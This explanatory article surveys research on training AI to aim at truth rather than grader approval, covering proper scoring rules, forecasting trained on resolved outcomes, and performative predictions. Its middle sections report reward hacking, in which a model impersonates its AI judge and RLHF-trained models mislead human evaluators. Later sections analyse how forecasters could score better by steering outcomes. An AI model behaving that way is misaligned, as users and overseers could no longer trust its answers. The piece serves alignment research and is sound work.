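# Training question-answering AI to aim at truth rather than approval

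## Truth, approval and the recorded score

A language model is a program that produces text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers build one in two stages. First, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Then it answers practice questions, the answers are graded, and training makes answers with high grades more likely. The grades come from people, other models, test suites or answer keys. All of these are sometimes wrong, so a wrong answer can get the same grade as a right one.

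Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat human errors, and that one trained to please human raters may produce errors they cannot detect. They attributed both problems to the training objective and doubted that larger models alone would fix them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, expect these problems to get worse as models take on work that people cannot check reliably.

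Researchers have proposed several ways to tie the grade more closely to the truth. Some would reward a model only for answers that nobody reads. Others score forecasts once the outcomes are known, look for truth in how consistent a model's answers are with one another, or keep a separate check that training never uses.

### How scores train a model

The answerer is the model that developers are training, and the grader is whatever judges its answers. In reinforcement learning, the answerer writes several answers to each practice question, with some randomness so that they differ, and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm then changes the answerer's weights slightly to make the better-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely, and moves on to the next batch. Whether an answer is true affects this training only through the grader's score.

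Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used a simple scoring rule to train two small models on sets of 750 factual questions. An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. If the grader accepts an answer with probability *p*, answering scores *p* on average, which is better than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above one half. But *p* equals the chance of being right only if the grader makes no mistakes. One of their graders, another language model at its default setting, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. The models trained with this grader learned to answer every question. One gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when the grader was an answer key.

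So a developer who wants to "train for accuracy" could be aiming at any of three things:

- **truth**: whether the answer is correct;
- **approval**: whether the grader accepts it, true or not;
- **the recorded score**: the number that the training process stores and learns from.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used separate symbols for truth, approval and the recorded score. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the recorded score usually comes from a second model trained to imitate human ratings. For programming tasks, they used an even simpler stand-in, recording a 1 whenever a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with human evaluators' judgments, compared with only 0.49 for actual correctness, so it predicted approval better than correctness did.

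The recorded score can also differ from approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge voted eight times on each answer, and the score was the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight gave 0.75. If the answerer broke a formatting rule for its reasoning, the score was −1 instead, even if the answer was correct and all eight votes favoured it.

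### A grader with 80 errors

Suppose a grader is wrong about 80 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. An answerer that always gives the answer the grader believes gets 100% approval, and 92% of its answers are true. An answerer that always gives the true answer gets 92% approval, because the grader rejects 80 of its answers. If each approved answer earns one point, training favours the first answerer by 80 points.

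The two answerers give the same answers and earn the same scores on the other 920 questions. They differ only on the 80 disagreement cases, where the true answer is not the approved one. The grader's own feedback provably cannot identify these cases. The total score is not much help either, because a recorded 92% could come from the truthful answerer or from one that shares all 80 of the grader's errors and adds 80 of its own, which is right only 84% of the time.

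Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the gap between approval and truth as an identity. In words:

approval − truth = (share of answers that are wrong × share of those the grader accepts) − (share that are right × share of those the grader rejects)

For the copier this is 0.08 × 1 − 0.92 × 0, or +8 points. For the truthful answerer it is 0 − 1 × 0.08, or −8 points. The identity also shows that approval can rise in two ways. The answerer can correct its wrong answers, or it can make them easier to accept, which takes no new knowledge of the subject. Approval can exceed truth by no more than the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is nearly always right has little to gain from fooling its grader.

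The effect of the 80 errors depends largely on whether they form a pattern. An answerer can memorise random slips on practice questions but cannot predict them on new ones, whereas it can learn the rule behind regular errors, such as those that follow from a common misconception. A comment on the post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* notes that where errors in the training data are predictable, a model that predicts people's answers can fit the data better than one that answers honestly.

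*ELK prize results*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a thought experiment about a diamond that should be on a pedestal. People would observe exactly the same thing in two possible worlds, but in the second the diamond is gone. A model is asked whether the diamond is still there. A "human simulator", which gives the answer a person would give from the observations, answers yes in both worlds. A "direct translator", which reports what the model itself has worked out, answers yes in the first world and no in the second. The two differ only in the second world, where people who see only the observations would grade the simulator higher. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* raises the same worry, that a model will learn to predict human answers instead of answering honestly. Scores on most questions don't show which of the two a model has learned, because both earn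 the same score.

### Approval rising without accuracy

Wen and colleagues made the best-known measurement with human graders. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. After training, approval rose by 9.4 points on the reading questions with a general-purpose reward model, by 6.0 points with one built for the task, and by 14.3 points on programming. Correctness barely changed in any of the three, but people accepted wrong answers more often. In the same order, those rates rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, from 41.0% to 65.1%, and from 29.6% to 47.9%. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's mistakes misled people far less often.

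Researchers dispute how much this reveals about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they regard as major bugs in the code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the answerer saw only the first 482 or so, usually too little to determine the right answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. When the excerpt is too short, the answerer can only guess and then argue well for its guess. Chandna and colleagues repaired the general-purpose reading setup, switching to a newer model with room for the full passage, and found that accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The original team replied that cutting off long texts is common in practice, and that withholding the passage from the reward model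 imitates people who have no time to read it.

People did become worse at spotting these models' errors, and the criticism doesn't change that. But it does weaken the result as evidence of what RLHF normally does, because in this setup the reading model mostly couldn't earn its reward by being right.

An August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues is a closer test, although its grader was an AI. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller and weaker model as judge, and used the reference answers only to measure accuracy. The judge's reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. The same model trained on the reference answers peaked at about 77%. The judge-trained model had learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, which appeared in roughly 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by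 60%. A trained critic that argued against each answer largely prevented the decline, but only after the researchers limited the length of its critiques, because long ones also fooled the judge.

The gap can be much wider when the answerer is weak. Zhou trained a small model on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its true accuracy stayed near 20%. The inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded exact correctness instead. But Zhou had suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low. With normal reasoning, accuracy was far higher and the gap shrank to roughly 9–13 points, as expected from the ceiling in the identity.

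Not every grader error spreads in this way. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers on the practice questions, but only 35–36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. The model had memorised the errors one at a time. Errors about a whole kind of question did spread. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct practice answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained with it then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. Habits of form also spread. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave long answers to new questions in every run. Impersonating the judge is such a habit, since it works on any question.

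People's ratings outside training show a similar split. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different written instructions, without further training, and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it. The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the model without special instructions. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time and the ordinary model 60%. A version told to agree and flatter was right only 9% of the time, yet people rated it about as highly as the ordinary model. The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, and the accuracy-first version's lower ratings may reflect the tone of its disagreement more than the disagreement itself.

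Some evidence also comes from training models for manner. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that researchers retrained five models to sound warmer, and that the warm versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Raters can reward warmth, although it is not the same as approval.

### Scores for probabilities

For many questions, nobody can be sure of the answer yet, but an answerer can give a probability. The grader then needs a formula to score that probability against the outcome. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives the answerer its best expected score when it reports the probability it actually believes.

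The Brier score is the commonest example. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster really believes that rain has a 70% chance. If it reports 70%, it pays 0.3² = 0.09 when rain comes and 0.7² = 0.49 when it stays dry, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 100%, it pays nothing when rain comes and 1 when it does not, for an average of 0.30. For any report *r* the average cost is

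0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)²

so every move away from 70%, in either direction, costs something.

Squaring the gap makes honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy. With the plain gap, a forecaster who is 70% sure would face an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so would do best by exaggerating. Pay schemes for human graders can have the same flaw. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators who were judging programs $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and a flat $2 for "unsure". Someone with no idea would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty. The researchers had meant to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warned that the stated confidences were not true probabilities.

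A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting its honest probability of whatever event the scorer records. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being true and a 90% chance of winning the grader's approval. If the scorer records approval, a report of 90% gets the best (lowest) expected Brier score, 0.09, while a report of 70% gets 0.13. The rule is still proper, but it rewards predicting the grader's approval rather than whether the answer is true.

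Anyone designing a scheme to tie scores to truth therefore has to answer three questions. The first is whether the score is set by a fact about the world, a person's verdict, or agreement among models. The second is whether an answer can raise the score without being more accurate, as the impersonations of the judge did. The third is which answer scores higher in the disagreement cases, where the true answer differs from the approved one.

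## Forecasters scored when events resolve

When a question is about the future, a developer can wait until the election is over or the court has ruled and then score the AI's stated probability against the outcome, so nobody has to judge the answer when it is given. The developer can use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best score on average for reporting honest probabilities. A persuasive argument for a wrong forecast doesn't improve the score, because the voters or judges who decide the outcome never read it.

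Waiting for each event would make training slow, so most researchers use events that have already happened but that the model has never read about. A language model's training text stops at some date, called its knowledge cutoff, so researchers can ask the model to forecast any event after that date.

### From a news story to a reward

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, train a forecaster in six steps:

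1. A program freezes a collection of news articles at a chosen date and, using only those articles, writes a yes-or-no question about a later event.
2. The forecaster, which is the model in training, gets the question and some of the articles. The program withholds everything from after the chosen date.
3. The forecaster writes four separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%.
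4. A resolver reads later news and records whether the event happened. Here it is a second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which training leaves unchanged. It does this work before training starts and never sees a forecast.
5. A proper scoring rule turns each probability and the recorded outcome into a reward.
6. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the four forecasts from each one. It then makes the reasoning behind the above-average forecasts more likely, and the reasoning behind the others less likely.

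The reward in this study was the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0. Suppose the four forecasts are 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and the event does not happen. They score −0.11, −0.22, −0.36 and −0.92, with an average of −0.40. Subtracting the average from each score gives +0.30, +0.18, +0.04 and −0.52, so training reinforces the reasoning that led to 10% the most.

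Subtracting the average score reduces the effect of luck. If an event surprises everyone, all four forecasts score badly, but training still favours the least bad one.

A single event can't show that 10% was a better forecast than 20%. If events of this kind happen one time in five, the 10% forecast scores slightly better when the event doesn't happen and much worse when it does. Its log score averages −0.54, compared with −0.50 for the 20% forecast. The scoring favors honest probabilities only on average over many questions, which is why these projects need thousands of them.

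### Results on unseen questions

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on questions dated from February 2025 onwards, including 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. On the Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179, a 27% improvement.

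Calibration error also halved, from 0.218 to 0.104. To calculate it, researchers sort the forecasts into bins, such as those between 60% and 70%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the events happened. The error is the average gap, with bins that hold more forecasts counting for more.

The improvement is large partly because the untrained model forecast so poorly. Its Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every question. Still, the trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model lowered its score only to 0.239. On 500 further questions from the same automated pipeline as the training data, the gain from training was smaller, about 19%.

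*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) describes a larger experiment. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others. Before this training, the model had a Brier score of 0.1861. Training with the Brier score as the reward lowered this to 0.1648. Training with the log score instead cut calibration error from 0.1099 to 0.0434.

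In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster that answered 28.5% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.204. The untrained model beat that by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model by 0.039. The constant forecast would also have had a calibration error of zero, despite containing no information about any particular event, so low calibration error is a good sign only if the Brier score is good too.

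Both studies come from Lightning Rod Labs, whose own tool built the training questions and recorded their outcomes. The company therefore has an interest in showing that such data works. The Metaculus result is the most reassuring part of the evidence because outsiders wrote its questions. The August study tested its models only on questions from the company's tool.

### Why rules with the same optimum train different forecasters

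The August study compared five proper scoring rules, keeping the model, questions and training steps the same. In theory, reporting the honest probability is the best strategy under all five, but the trained models differed.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 663 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 454 |
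| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8), most sensitive at low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8), most sensitive near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 2,692 |

The same report is best under the Brier and log scores, but the two rules penalize mistakes differently. If an event happens, a forecast that gave it 10% beats one that gave it 1% by 0.17 under the Brier score, about the same as the 0.20 advantage of a 60% forecast over a 40% one. Under the log score, the first gap is 2.30 and the second is only 0.41, so the log score puts far more pressure on the model to avoid being nearly certain and wrong.

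These differences matter only when training is limited or the model can't find the ideal answer. Here, training stopped after 200 steps, and each step used just eight forecasts per question. Under those limits, a model improves most where its reward is most sensitive. Beta(8,8) gives nearly the same reward to forecasts of 1% and 10%, and the model trained with it ended up with nearly as much calibration error as the untrained one.

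Small differences in the table may be chance, because each row comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions three times each, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and still had the lower average calibration error. A statistical breakdown of the errors found another consistent difference, which was that the Brier-trained forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained ones had less random noise.

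A detail of the training algorithm can also undo the benefits of a proper scoring rule. These studies use a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *ALPHABET* that this division can change which probability training favours.

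Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model's forecasts are all close to 90%. If the event happens, the forecasts all get good Brier scores that hardly differ. If it doesn't, the scores are poor and differ about nine times as much. Dividing by the spread of the scores therefore gives the poor scores only a ninth of their proper weight relative to the good ones. According to a formula derived by Ye and colleagues, training then favours a forecast of almost 99% instead of 90%. In their experiments, dividing by the spread made forecasts too extreme and worsened their scores, although the model picked the right outcome about as often. Both Lightning Rod studies leave out the division.

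Open-ended questions raise a further problem, because the forecaster chooses an answer as well as a probability. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, built a dataset of about 52,000 such questions called OpenForesight. One of their examples asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives a name and its confidence *q* that the name is right. They first tried a reward based on the Brier score:

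- a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)²;
- a wrong answer earns −*q*².

If the model's best guess has a chance *p* of being right, its best policy is to give that guess with confidence *p*, which earns an average reward of *p*². For a hard question where *p* is 5%, the average reward is 0.0025. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0, which is almost as good. The model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples, which left it few chances to learn which kinds of guess turn out right.

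Chandak and colleagues added one point for every right answer. This raised the average reward for the 5% guess to 0.0525, 21 times what it had been, while "Unknown" still earned nothing. The share of samples answered "Unknown" fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose with no loss on the Brier measure. The best policy is still to give the most likely answer with honest confidence, but the extra point makes that policy easier to learn on hard questions. Rewarding accuracy alone did not discourage overconfidence, and the model did worse on the Brier measure than if it had stated zero confidence in every answer.

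### Live questions and replayed news

The Lightning Rod studies give the forecaster its evidence. Two 2026 projects train forecasters to look for evidence as well as to predict, one on events that have not yet resolved and the other on archived news.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models on a daily cycle of forecasts. At 20:00 their system presents 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature will fall within a certain range. The model must search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stores the search, the reasoning and the forecast. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes, assigns the rewards and updates the model. The researchers trained three small models for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same set of 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved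 from day to day.

Live training keeps the outcome from leaking into the evidence, because the outcome doesn't exist yet. But the models could look up odds on prediction markets, where people bet on events, and Han and colleagues have not yet measured how much this helped. A model that learns to find and copy these odds will score well. Finding other people's forecasts is a useful skill, but it is little evidence of the model's own judgment.

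AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues' October 2026 system, trains on 1,028 events that have already resolved on Polymarket, a prediction market. The model forecasts each event as of several dates, and for each date it can search only the articles available by then. One outcome can therefore be used to score several forecasts, so the events provide 3,965 exercises.

Training lowered the Brier score of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, from 0.731 to 0.626 on later events. These figures look worse than the earlier ones because this version of the score sums the squared errors over every possible outcome and can reach 2. Giving each outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. Training with only one date per event lowered the model's score to 0.668. The extra dates helped most with early forecasts, improving the score by 0.072 for those made more than two weeks ahead and by only 0.017 for those made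 in the last three days.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the model had become better at finding evidence or at using it. They gave several models the articles the untrained version had found, then those the trained version had found. Every model scored better with the second set, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, and some of it remained when the models had no articles.

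### AI against professional forecasters

On short-term questions, the best AI systems now roughly match professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still have an edge as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the ten best, trailing the professionals by about 12 points.

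The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reached a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, disputes this conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, although it concedes that the sample is small. It also argues that the benchmark has a basic flaw that another round of human forecasts would not fix.

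Matching individual experts is also easier than matching a market. AlphaBet's training cut the gap between the model's log score and the betting crowd's from 0.73 to 0.40, but the crowd still scored better. The crowd also scored better than the larger models in the comparison, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

None of these contests isolates the effect of outcome-based training. They rank complete systems, and a system may do well because it has a stronger underlying model, runs better searches or averages many forecasts.

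### Scoring confidence against an answer key

A developer who already has an answer key can score confidence without waiting for events to resolve. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence. Its reward is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, minus the squared difference between its confidence and that 1 or 0. The same reward formula later produced many "Unknown" answers in OpenForesight.

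The test of RLCR used a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. Some of the necessary paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the questions to create uncertainty. Ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03. On six other question sets, the calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with ordinary training. That is an improvement, but a 21-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy is still large for anyone relying on that confidence.

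Damani and colleagues prove that this reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to match the key and states the probability of a match. The result would not hold if a log penalty replaced the squared one. A model could then score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0, than by giving an answer with an even chance of being right, which would earn −0.19 on average. Yes-or-no forecasters can't do this, because they don't choose which event they are forecasting.

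The proof is about matching the answer key, which is the same as being right only if the key has no mistakes. Suppose 80 of the key's 1,000 answers are wrong, and the model can produce the true answer to every question. How it should answer depends on whether it can identify which of the key's answers are wrong.

If it can't tell, any true answer has a 92% chance of matching. Its best strategy is to give the true answer with 92% confidence, even when it has no doubt about the fact. This earns it about 846 points over the whole set.

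If the model can tell which 80 entries in the key are wrong, it could give the true answer every time, with full confidence on the 920 good entries and zero confidence on the other 80. That would earn 920 points. Giving the key's answer every time with full confidence would earn 1,000, so copying the key is worth 80 points more, just as copying the grader with 80 errors was under approval. Asking for a confidence reveals the model's uncertainty, but the key's answer still earns more than the true one where they disagree.

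### The resolver is still a grader

Training scores forecasters against a resolver's record of each outcome, not the outcome itself. Unlike the outcome, the record can be wrong in the way that an answer key can, because a resolver can misread an article, miss a correction or believe a false report.

Some questions also require considerable judgment to resolve. One question in the August dataset is whether an India–Russia summit statement will confirm a new way of making payments outside the SWIFT banking network. The system has to be ready for use or in active deployment to count, so talks about it are not enough. Careful readers could disagree about whether a vague announcement qualifies.

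In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues argue that because the resolver never sees the forecasts, its errors add noise without giving the forecaster anything to exploit. They are right about persuasion, and in that respect the resolver is a big improvement over an ordinary grader. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model learned to impersonate its judge, which would have gained it nothing if the judge had never read its answers.

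Even random errors shift the best forecast. If the resolver records the wrong outcome 5% of the time, it will record a "yes" for an event with a 90% chance only 86% of the time, so a forecast of 86% gets the best average score. Training then teaches the model to be slightly too cautious about near-certainties.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones. Suppose the resolver marks an event as "no" whenever it finds no report of it, and the press covers only 60% of events of a certain kind. If such an event has a 50% chance of happening, the resolver will record it as having happened 30% of the time. A forecaster that predicts 30% will therefore score better than one that predicts 50%. The forecaster can learn this pattern from the training data without seeing or influencing the resolver. Yue and Vance found the same thing with ordinary graders.

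Turtel and colleagues don't report how often their resolver is wrong, so the size of this problem is unknown. An independent check of a few hundred outcomes would help, particularly if it compared well-covered events with obscure ones. FutureWorld avoids some of the problem by using a separate routine to read results from each website, which works well for temperatures and prices. Errors in those results would usually come from the website itself.

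OpenForesight also needs a grader to decide whether the forecaster's answer matches the recorded one, for example whether "Geoffrey Hinton" is the same as "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". Chandak and colleagues use a small language model for this, and manual checks found it right at least 95% of the time. Unlike a resolver, the grader reads the forecaster's answer, so a forecaster could in principle learn to phrase answers in ways that the grader wrongly accepts, though answers of one to three words leave little room for this.

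### Leaked outcomes

If the outcome leaks into the evidence, the model is rewarded for finding it instead of forecasting. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between leaks through the model's reading material and leaks through what the model has already memorised.

Forecasting questions often contain their own answers. OpenForesight's questions come from articles that already report the answer, and more than 40% of the questions that passed the early filters contained it word for word. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Chandak and colleagues had a second model rewrite the passages that gave the answer away, then discarded any question where the answer still appeared. Lightning Rod's approach carries less risk of this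 problem because its program writes each question before it has access to the outcome.

Dates can also be misleading because news outlets sometimes report an event weeks late, so a question may appear to be about the future when older articles already contain the answer. Websites also update old pages, which makes an ordinary web search unsafe even with a date limit. Chandak and colleagues instead used a fixed archive and withheld all articles from the last month before each question's resolution date. They also searched for the earliest date on which the answer to each test question was known, but did not do this for the training questions because of the cost.

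Memorised outcomes are harder to rule out. Turtel and colleagues state that all their training events resolved after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff, but Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3 has no official cutoff date and was released in April 2025. The training forecasts in *Future-as-Label* end in January 2025 and the test forecasts begin in February, so the model may already have read about some of the events. Memorisation is less likely in AlphaBet, because the public version of its base model dates from 28 July 2025 and its first training forecast from 1 August.

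### Questions that drop out

Some questions never get an outcome. Over five days of FutureWorld, 35.65% of questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, because of late publication, postponements and cancellations. Han and colleagues discard them after one attempt. Lightning Rod discards questions that its resolver can't settle with confidence.

Discarding questions that the resolver can't settle can bias training as well as waste data, because the discarded questions may not be a random sample. A signed agreement is usually announced, but a failure to sign one may not be. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and the resolver can settle 90% of the cases where it happens but only half of those where it doesn't. Then about 64% of the scored cases will be "yes", and training will reward the model for predicting 64%, even though every recorded outcome is correct. A developer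 could reduce the bias by trying to resolve the questions again later, and could estimate what remains by having people investigate a sample of the discarded questions.

The questions that get scored are also a narrow selection. Most concern events that newspapers cover and that resolve within three months, and FutureWorld's resolve within a day. OpenForesight excludes questions whose answers are numerical or longer than a few words. Training on OpenForesight also improved the model's calibration on general-knowledge and science tests, but those tests have answer keys, so the results don't show whether calibration also improves on questions that nobody can check.

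Replayed events are also convenient because forecasts can't affect them, whereas forecasts of open events can affect the outcome once people read and act on them. Waiting will never reveal some facts, such as that the diamond is missing in the Alignment Research Center's thought experiment. A resolver that has only people's observations will record that the diamond is safe, however long it waits, so a forecaster will score best by predicting that record.

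## Forecasts that change what they predict

If a newspaper forecasts that a bank is likely to fail, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A forecast of heavy traffic can turn out wrong because it persuades drivers to take another road. Researchers call forecasts like these performative, a term that spread through machine learning after the paper *Performative Prediction* (2020).

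The problem is much older than AI. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces it to a long debate about whether anyone can predict social events at all. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, showed that a public forecast can still be accurate if the outcome responds smoothly to it. At least one forecast, called a fixed point, will then come true after people have reacted to it.

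When readers will act on a forecast, the honest answer is a fixed point, which is a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty when nobody reacts to the forecast, but it can reward a different answer when people do.

### A false forecast with a better score

Suppose an AI forecasts whether a pharmacy will run out of a medicine this week. A warning makes people stock up, so if the AI reports a probability *p* of a shortage, the actual probability becomes 0.2 + 0.4*p*. That is 20% if the AI reports 0% and 60% if it reports 100%.

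An accurate report has to equal the probability it produces. If reporting *p* makes the chance of a shortage 0.2 + 0.4*p*, the only accurate report is *p* = 1/3. Its squared error is (2/3)² when there is a shortage and (1/3)² when there isn't, which averages 0.222. If the AI reports 0 instead, the chance of a shortage is 20%. The squared error is then 1 when there is a shortage and 0 otherwise, which averages only 0.200. The AI therefore gets a better score for calling a shortage impossible than for reporting its probability accurately.

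Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, explain results like this by splitting the Brier score into two parts. If *q* is the event's actual probability, the average cost is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is the forecaster's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when *q* is 50%. Normally a forecaster can reduce only the first part, but when people react to the forecast, the forecaster can reduce the second too.

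| Reported probability | Actual probability | Error part | Unpredictability part | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 60% | 44% | 0.026 | 0.246 | 0.272 |

The total works out at 0.2 + 0.2*p*², so the score gets worse with every step away from zero.

Even a forecaster that only gives accurate forecasts may have a reason to steer events. Suppose that forecasting a 10% chance of a peace agreement would discourage the negotiators and make the chance 10%, while forecasting 50% would encourage them and make it 50%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the expected squared error would be 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The forecaster would get a better score for the forecast that makes peace less likely, because the outcome is easier to predict when the negotiations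 will probably fail.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example of a bank run with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The Brier score rates the 10% and 90% forecasts equally, although one leaves the bank fairly safe and the other almost certainly ruins it. Announcing that a run is certain scores best. Under their formula, this makes a run 94.6% likely, so the expected penalty is only 0.054.

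### What a different scoring rule can fix

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one that makes the honest report the single best choice when nobody reacts) can fail in this way, even when people's reactions are weak and there is only one fixed point. These failures are also common, since for a smooth reaction drawn at random from a broad class, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%.

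They also limit how large the error can be. The strength of the reaction is the most that the probability can move for each point of change in the forecast. Under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring report and the actual probability is at most this strength multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. In the pharmacy example, the strength is 0.4 and the report of 0% is 50 points from the middle, so the limit is 20 points, which equals the actual error. If the strength were 0.05, the error could be at most 2.5 points. For many everyday questions, such as tomorrow's temperature, the strength is zero.

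The log score is less vulnerable in the pharmacy example. The best-scoring report is about 18%, which makes the chance of a shortage about 27%. The error is nine percentage points instead of 20, partly because the log score's penalty for reporting 0% is unlimited if a shortage happens.

For yes-or-no questions, a developer can make the error as small as desired if there is a known limit on how strongly the outcome reacts to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with a scoring rule whose penalties for misreporting rise exponentially with the reported probability. At every point, the penalty outweighs most of what the forecaster could gain by steering the outcome. But the rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and they prove that every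 rule with the same guarantee has this defect. An AI trained with such a rule might forecast badly at probabilities where accuracy earns little reward. It would still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point.

With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The forecaster can shift probability among the outcomes in ways that barely affect its score directly, and some of these shifts may provoke a reaction that makes the result more predictable. When reactions are weak, the unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to their strength. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and randomly chosen reactions, the best-scoring forecast differed from the actual probabilities by an average distance of 0.10.

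### Fining forecasters for false reports

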